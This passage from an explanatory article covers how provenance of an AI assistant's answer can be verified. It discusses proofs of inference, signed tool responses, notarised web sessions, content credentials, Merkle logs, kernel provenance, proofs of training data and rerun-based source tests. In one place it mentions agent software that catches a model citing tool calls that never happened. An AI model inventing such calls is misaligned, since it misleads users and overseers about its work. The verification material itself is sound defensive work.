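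A wrong R can pass only if its errors happen to cancel for the chosen v. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime p, so numbers start again from zero when they reach p. If v is random, a wrong R then passes with a probability of at most 1/p. In Solberg's system, Sable, p is 2,130,706,433, and further randomness reduces the error bound for the whole interactive proof to 2⁻¹⁰³.

In this example the verifier sees all three matrices. A full proof avoids that:

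1. The provider commits to the weights once and publishes the commitment.
2. After a run, it also commits to the intermediate numbers.
3. A hash of the commitments determines the random challenges, which play the role of v. The provider can't predict them before it has committed, and the verifier doesn't have to take part.
4. The provider answers the challenges. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to a claim about a single random point in 30 rounds.
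5. The provider opens the commitments at the points required. To keep the weights secret, it adds random masks that hide the real values but still allow the check.

Arithmetic modulo p makes it possible to cheat. If p were 23, then 7 × 4 would equal 5, so a false calculation could satisfy the equations. A proof must therefore also show that the numbers stay small enough not to wrap around. This constraint matters in Sable, where a single sum of products can reach about a quarter of p.

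Ordinary floating-point rounding is hard to express in these equations, so most systems first replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof then applies to that version. If the provider answers users with the original model instead, a genuine answer may have no valid proof.

### Proving times in 2026

The largest model proved so far is apparently Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system used, FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that an earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, which is more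 than 5,000 times as fast, though the comparison doesn't account for differences in hardware.

Sable can prove answers only from smaller models than FlashProve can, but it accepts longer texts. The table's figures for Sable come from Solberg. Its figures for FlashProve come from Solberg and from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

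| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 110 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second (4,096-token text) |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB (4,096-token text) |
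| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds (4,096-token text) |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The two systems used different GPUs and different baselines, so their speeds show the general scale but not which is faster. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. According to noze, the startup Attestable has published an early figure of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100.

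These times are practical for answers that someone may later dispute, but not yet for every answer. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out many cases that matter for provenance. A company's annual report is much longer than that, so d1 would fit in the context only if the search program had supplied just a short passage.

Every proof uses up some of the masking that hides the weights in FlashProve's commitment. A commitment covers about 16 million requests before the provider has to make a new one, which takes about 39 minutes. Sable has no masks, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open models, or auditors who may see the weights anyway.

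### What the proofs cover

A proof can cover less than the word suggests. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. Another setting covers every token of a stored reply, but holds them to a looser standard than being the most probable. Solberg, who developed a rival system, also points out that a shortened reply still passes as a complete one. A provider could cut "€46 million, according to an unaudited draft" after "million" and prove what remains. Despite Solberg's competing interest, this criticism concerns the statement being proved and is not a matter of taste. Sable covers the stopping rule as well as every generated token.

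The whole-number versions also differ from the original models. FlashProve's version ranked a different token first from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B did so at 13.7% of positions. These differences don't necessarily make the answers worse. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But a provider that serves the original model can't expect to prove its answers afterwards.

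Song's system, which is not an Anthropic project despite its name, tries to avoid this problem by keeping the original model. Software records the run, and the provider proves a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. If half the work is wrong, one random check has a 1/2 chance of missing it, and 105 checks have a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance. Even a provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting past those checks. In tests on five models, the rounding tolerances rejected none of several million honestly computed steps.

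The default settings, however, allow a provider to skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the generated tokens. They are enough to catch a provider who sends the whole request to a cheaper model, but not to protect a figure such as "€46 million", where replacing the single token "46" would change the answer completely. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth raises the total number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073. Generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights already took 450 seconds under a weaker security setting.

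*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only part of the run. The provider commits to the intermediate numbers, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an older system that proves the complete run, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The partial check gives weaker evidence than a complete proof, and the provider must reveal the weights on the path.

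Complete proofs can also fail if the software that checks them has a bug. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A flaw in the verifier could let a false proof through. A flaw in the prover would be less dangerous to the reader, but it could expose the weights.

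### Proofs and the reasons for an answer

An exact replay or a complete proof can meet the binding condition for the model's part of the work. Either one ties the answer to particular weights, settings and context, including the exact text of each document. If the context must stay private, the provider can commit to it and later reveal only the passage from d1. The proof does not check whether the documents are authentic, so it would still be valid if someone had forged the annual report.

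The proof also meets part of the consistency condition, because it shows that this computation produces "€46 million" from this context. It doesn't show that the model converted dollars to euros, and it would also succeed if the model had recalled the figure from its training. If the model added "[d1]" or a chain-of-thought, the proof would confirm that the model wrote that text, but not that it used the document or the stated reasoning to reach the figure.

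Proofs can still help with tests of why the model gave an answer. When an operator reports the result of a removal test on a closed model, the user normally has to trust the report. The operator could instead prove the output of each altered run. To show that {d1, r} is a minimal set, it would need one proof that the model gives "€46 million" from both inputs and two more that it gives something else when either is missing. At Sable's price for a 4,096-token text, the three proofs would cost about 19 cents.

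Attested hardware could sign the same three results with less computation, if the user trusts the chip. Either way, the results come from altered runs, so the limits of removal tests still apply.

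## Proving where the inputs came from and that nothing was left out

A reader who has proof that a model computed "€46 million" from a given context still needs evidence of where each input came from and some reason to believe that the record lists all of them.

### Signed sources and tool responses

The company behind the currency tool could sign every response with a key it keeps private and publish a matching public key for checking the signatures. Nobody without the private key could produce a valid signature for a different rate. The signature has to cover the request and the time as well as the rate, 0.92. Otherwise, the operator could pass off the rate for another currency as the dollar rate, or an old rate as a new one.

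A signature proves where data came from, but not that the data is correct. If the company's database contains a wrong rate, its server will sign that rate. Northfield can likewise sign an annual report that contains a misprint or a lie.

Two recent designs for AI agents put the key in the agent's software instead of in the tool. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes software that writes a receipt for every tool call, with hashes of the request and the result, and then checks the model's statements against the receipts. On a benchmark of 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error, it caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. Each receipt carries an HMAC, a code that depends on a secret key. The same key makes and checks the code, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The receipts can therefore catch a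 model that invents tool calls, which is Basu's aim, but they don't protect a user against the operator. The HMAC in the printed example also doesn't cover the number of results, although Basu says that changing this number would invalidate the receipt.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures, which outsiders can check but not forge. Its software has no function for signing the model's own prose, so a model can't turn a made-up result into a receipt. But the agent's software does the signing, so a receipt for an exchange rate of 0.92 shows what that software recorded, which may differ from what the currency company sent.

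The Model Context Protocol doesn't solve this problem. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the protocol standardises messages but not how to establish trust, and that the agent's software accepts each server's own list of its tools. The paper proposes that every server publish a signed statement, which the agent's software would check before using any of that server's tools. This check would establish which server the agent is using, but the statement doesn't cover individual results.

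Most web pages carry no signature that a visitor could pass on. An encrypted connection assures the visitor's software that it has reached the right site, but both sides then protect their messages with the same secret keys. A visitor could therefore write a false page and encrypt it correctly, so a saved session proves nothing to anyone else. The open-source project TLSNotary addresses this with a third party, called a notary. In outline:

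1. The visitor's software and the notary each hold a share of the session keys. They have to cooperate to send the request, and the site responds as usual.
2. The visitor's software commits to the encrypted response before it receives the notary's share, when it can't yet forge anything.
3. The notary signs the commitment without seeing the page.
4. The visitor can later reveal part of the page, such as the line with the exchange rate, and anyone can check it against the signature.

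An assistant's operator could use this to show what a site returned. A reader would have to trust that the operator and the notary did not collude, since together they hold the complete keys. The site may also show other visitors something different.

### Content credentials in 2026

Content Credentials are signed records that travel with a file and state, for example, which camera or program produced it and how it was edited. The signature covers a hash of the content, so a verifier can detect later changes to the file. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and people use it mostly for images and video.

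The standard is well past the experimental stage. C2PA announced version 2.3 in February 2026. In July, it published *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) and announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Software checks a trust list to decide whether to accept a signature. According to C2PA (2025), certificate issuers can join the list if they meet the coalition's requirements, and a second list covers the services that confirm the time of signing. An older, interim list has been frozen since 1 January 2026, but C2PA still treats content as valid under the old rules if it was signed while the certificate was valid.

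A conformance programme checks whether products implement the standard correctly, at two levels of security. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The programme does not check whether content is true, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* stresses that the standard is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

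If Northfield attached such a credential to its annual report, the operator could check it before using the file. But the signature covers the whole file, and a search program usually extracts the text and adds only a passage to the context. A reader would have to repeat the extraction or trust that the operator did it correctly. Northfield could avoid this by hashing each passage separately and signing one hash computed from all the passage hashes, a method that also protects logs.

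### Logs that reveal later changes

The simplest protected log is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing one entry changes every later hash, so the last hash stands for the whole log. To check a single entry, however, a reader has to work through the rest of the chain. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter, as it does for a file of weights. Suppose the log of the Northfield run has eight entries:

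1. The user's question
2. The search request
3. The annual report, d1
4. The press release, d2
5. The article, d3
6. The request for the exchange rate
7. The result, 0.92
8. The answer, "€46 million"

The software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then combines the hashes in pairs:

```
h12 = hash(h1, h2)      h34 = hash(h3, h4)
h56 = hash(h5, h6)      h78 = hash(h7, h8)
h1234 = hash(h12, h34)  h5678 = hash(h56, h78)
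root  = hash(h1234, h5678)
```

To prove that entry 7 is in the log, the operator shows the entry and three hashes: h8, h56 and h1234. The reader hashes the entry to get h7, combines it with h8 to get h78, combines h56 with that to get h5678, and combines h1234 with that to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator published, the log contained this entry. *Epistemic Guard* stores its receipts in this kind of tree and puts one prefix before entries and another before pairs of hashes. Without the prefixes, someone could present a pair of hashes as an entry.

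All this helps only if someone besides the operator has a copy of the root. An operator who keeps the root private can change 0.92 to 0.95, quickly rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. Sending the root to the user with the answer prevents this. Publishing it in one place for everyone also stops the operator from showing different logs to different people.

The tree doesn't protect against omissions or false entries made before the operator computes the root. If the operator never records the press release, the remaining seven entries still produce a valid root, and every proof works. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a hash-chained ledger of a model's training and acknowledges the same limit. An auditor can confirm that the ledger is intact and internally consistent, but not that the developer carried out the training as described.

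Records kept by other parties can expose some omissions. If the currency company numbered its signed responses to each customer, a log with responses 6 and 8 but not 7 would be visibly incomplete. This works only if the source cooperates and the call reached it.

### Why a record cannot show its own completeness

Omissions are a harder problem than later changes, as a short argument shows:

1. Take a run in which the model received d1, d3 and r, and a record that lists all three.
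2. Take another run in which the model also received d2 and gave the same answer, and a record from which the operator left d2 out.
3. The two records can be identical.
4. A reader therefore can't tell from the record alone which of the two runs it describes.
5. Evidence of completeness has to come from how inputs reach the model. If every input must pass through one point, and that point records each input before letting it through, then a missing entry means that there was no such input.

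Bates, Tian and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, present Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), which record what the programs on a computer read, write and send. Programs reach files and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux kernel already checks whether a program may carry out a security-sensitive operation, and earlier researchers had formally verified that no such operation bypasses these checks. LPM adds a recording step directly after each check, more than 170 in total. If LPM can't record an operation, the kernel refuses it, so an attacker who overloads the recorder will halt the computer rather than act unrecorded.

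In tests, recording slowed the computer by as little as 2.7%. The guarantee depends on the kernel not being compromised, because code inside it could interfere with the recorder. A security chip measures the software as it starts, so another computer can confirm which kernel is running. But *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, which presents a later project called CamFlow, reports that none of the earlier systems was widely adopted, for reasons including excessive overhead, outdated kernels and too much data.

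Complete records can also be too coarse. Bates and colleagues give the example of a program that converts two images, a.png and b.png, to a.jpg and b.jpg. The kernel observes only that one program reads two files and writes two others, so LPM has to treat each output as coming from both inputs. They changed the program to report which input went into which output. LPM accepts the report only if a hash shows that the program was unmodified when it started.

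For an assistant, the natural place to record sources is the model's input. A proof or hardware attestation that the model produced the answer from context C covers all of C, and the model has nothing else to work with except its weights and settings. If the operator reveals C, a reader can be sure that the model was given no other documents. The record may still omit earlier steps, such as the search program finding and discarding documents.

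Model memory has no such point. The weights enter the computation together, and LPM would record only that the server opened a file of weights. That entry is complete but useless because it is the same for every answer. The image converter had the same problem, which was solved by a reliable report from the program. A language model can't supply such a report, because any explanation it generates of where a fact came from is only more sampled text.

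### Proofs of what a model was trained on

The training texts did pass through a single point once, when the developer's software fed them to the model. Some researchers therefore try to make that stage checkable. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript with the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier then has three main tools:

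- Retraining. The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the result with the reported weights, allowing for small hardware differences.
- Memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well, and the effect fades later. If the developer really used certain texts between two checkpoints, the model's loss on them should drop at the second one, relative to its loss on texts it has never seen.
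- Data order. A hash of the entire dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing one letter gives a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

The researchers tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Checking 1% of the data for memorisation would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. The tests detected made-up checkpoints and cases where the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

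Undeclared additions are harder to find. The verifier can't test whether the model memorised texts that the verifier doesn't know about, and will notice them only if it retrains the right segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It would likewise miss a single article about Northfield. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, and it requires the verifier to have access to the data and the weights.

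Later work has made the checks harder to evade. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to the checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and the verifier then repeats segments chosen using randomness generated after that commitment. Fifty random checks have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false segment if a tenth of the segments are false, but only a 5% chance if one in a thousand is.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step instead. For each update of the weights, their software adds an entry to a signed chain with a hash of the texts used and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. During training, it also repeats a random sample of the updates to check them. A verifier can later ask whether a given text was in the training data, but full protection against false answers requires the developer to disclose the data. The method increased training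 time by at most 19% for models with up to 2 billion weights.

In the experiments, the software repeated 1% of the updates. That check alone would catch a developer about 95% of the time if they used undeclared texts in 300 updates, but only 1% of the time if they used them in a single update. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a deliberately obscured program on their own machine, so it gives a much weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof.

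Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove that assumption but are far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the small GPT-2 model would take half a year, even if a language model's steps were no harder to prove. In their own system, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them, which avoids proving each training step. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds.

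This doesn't show what the model was trained on. An auditor could test whether the model has a suspiciously low loss on an article about Northfield, which often indicates memorisation, but the model may also predict the article well because it was trained on similar ones. *ZKPROV* (2025) binds a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step. This makes the proof practical to compute, but undeclared text could enter at any unproved step.

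A reader can sometimes use dates to rule out the model's memory as a source without seeing the training texts. If the developer published a hash of the weights in January and Northfield first announced its revenue in March, the model can't have learned the figure in training unless someone leaked it earlier, though it could still have guessed. For older facts, even a perfect proof of what the corpus contained wouldn't show which texts led to the answer.

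### Claims that a rerun can check

Removal tests turn some statements about sources into claims that other people can check. To claim that {d1, r} is enough, the operator publishes the two inputs, the settings and the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. A checker can then rerun the software with only those inputs to test whether they are enough, and once without each listed source to test whether that source is needed. Checking a list of k sources therefore takes k + 1 runs, however many documents the operator searched to find them. If the software samples, each run is only one draw, so each test needs repeated runs. If 59 runs never produce "€46 million", the checker can be 95% confident that its probability is below 5%.

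A reader may also want to know whether the record lists every set that would have been enough. Reruns can settle this for the context if the model is monotone, so that adding text never removes the answer. Suppose the record claims that the minimal sets are {d1, r} and {d2, r}. Four runs test the claim:

| Inputs | Expected result |
|---|---|
| d1 and r | €46 million |
| d2 and r | €46 million |
| d1, d2 and d3 | A different answer or none |
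| d3 and r | A different answer or none |

Any set that contains one of the first two also gives the answer. Every other set lies within one of the last two, so it can't give the answer. The four runs therefore determine the result for all 16 subsets and confirm the polynomial (d1 + d2) · r, except for how often each input is used. This follows from the database definitions, but real models are only approximately monotone, as the tests of BLIP showed.

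The last two runs also test for model memory. If the model remembered Northfield's dollar revenue, it could still answer "€46 million" from d3 and r, which would show the reader that it could get the revenue figure from outside the listed sources.

Anyone with suitable hardware can carry out these checks on an open model, but the operator of a closed model would have to add a proof or an attestation for each run.

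### When part of the record is secret

All these checks require someone to see the inputs, which may be confidential. Acar and colleagues define precisely when a partial record reveals information. Let t be a run, P(t) the part of its record that a reader sees, and Q(t) the yes-or-no answer to some question about the run.

- P discloses Q if runs that look the same to the reader always have the same answer. If P(t) = P(t′), then Q(t) = Q(t′).
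- P obfuscates Q if every run t has a counterpart t′ that looks the same but has the opposite answer. Then P(t) = P(t′) but Q(t) ≠ Q(t′).

The two definitions are not exact opposites, because a partial record may reveal the answer for some runs but not others. The completeness argument fits the first definition, because an ordinary record does not show whether the operator left out an input. A run with an omission can produce the same record as a run without one.

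Suppose the annual report is a confidential draft and the operator blacks out the $50 million. The record still shows the exchange rate, the answer and the note "revenue multiplied by rate". Anyone can divide 46 by 0.92 to get 50 and, allowing for rounding, conclude that the revenue is between about $49.5 million and $50.5 million, so the operator has hidden almost nothing. A zero-knowledge proof that the hidden figure times 0.92 gives 46 would not help, because the statement it proves reveals the figure. To hide the figure, the operator would have to drop the formula, which a reader needs to understand the answer.

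Even the origin of a value can reveal a secret. Acar and colleagues illustrate this with the program "if x ≠ 1 then (y, y) else (z, w)", where x is secret. If z and w are both 42, the result is (42, 42), which could have come from either branch. But where-provenance shows that the two 42s came from different places, so x must be 1.

A record can also reveal a secret source after the sensitive entries are deleted. Chong, in *Towards Semantics for Provenance Security*, distinguishes secret data from secret provenance. The subject of a letter of recommendation may know who wrote it but not what it says, while a researcher may read the reviews of their paper but not learn who wrote them. Suppose an assistant follows a public rule to use the audited accounts if they exist and an internal memo otherwise. A reader who knows there are no audited accounts can infer that the assistant used the memo,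 even if the record doesn't mention it. Chong gives a small program with this structure for which no partial record can keep the source secret. His definitions also drop the fidelity requirement, because a record with gaps might not contain enough information to predict other runs.

Often it is enough to protect one of the two answers, which Acar and colleagues call positive obfuscation. The record may reveal that the assistant did not use the memo, but if the assistant did use it, the record must leave room for doubt. Acar and colleagues also cite a Word document, published in 2003, about British intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. Its change history revealed the names of contributors who were supposed to remain secret.

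A Merkle tree lets an operator reveal one entry and withhold the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest committing to the structure of an agent's log, which could expose deletions and reordering without revealing the contents. They also warn that selective disclosure can remove exactly the material a verifier would want to check.

### Which claims a reader can check

The table lists claims that a record of "€46 million" might contain. "Available" means that the technique exists, though it may not withstand every opponent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI models. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but none was rated adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

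| Claim | How to check it | Who must be trusted | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield issued this annual report | Signature or content credential | Northfield to guard its key, and the issuer of its certificate | Yes, if Northfield signs its files |
| The currency tool returned 0.92 | Signature on the request, result and time | The tool's operator | Yes, if the tool signs its responses |
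| A website returned this page | Notarised session | The notary, and the issuer of the site's certificate | Yes, with special software |
| Nobody has changed the log | Merkle root held outside the operator's control | Whoever keeps the root | Yes |
| The context contained only these inputs, and this model gave this answer | Exact replay, attestation or zero-knowledge proof | Nobody else for a replay, the chip's manufacturer for attestation, the authors of the checking software for a proof | Yes for replay of open models and for suitable chips; proofs for some models and limited lengths |
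| These sources are enough, and each is needed | One rerun, plus one per source | Nobody else for an open model; otherwise as in the row above | Yes for open models |
| No other set of inputs in the context would have been enough | Further reruns | As in the row above, and the model must be monotone | Yes for open models, but not conclusive |
| The developer trained the model on this corpus | Retraining of random segments, or a record of every update | An auditor who sees the data, or the recording software | In experiments with up to 2 billion weights |
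| The corpus did not contain a certain article | A query to a record of every update, or weights committed before the article appeared | The recording software, or whoever confirms the date | Dates yes; queries only in experiments, which could miss a single article |
| The model took the 50 from d1 and not from d2 | No conclusive check; changed figures and internal analysis give evidence | Whoever interprets the tests | No |
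| The model learned the figure from a certain training text | No conclusive check | – | No |
| The $50 million is correct | Comparison with independent evidence | Northfield's auditors, for example | Outside the reach of any provenance record |
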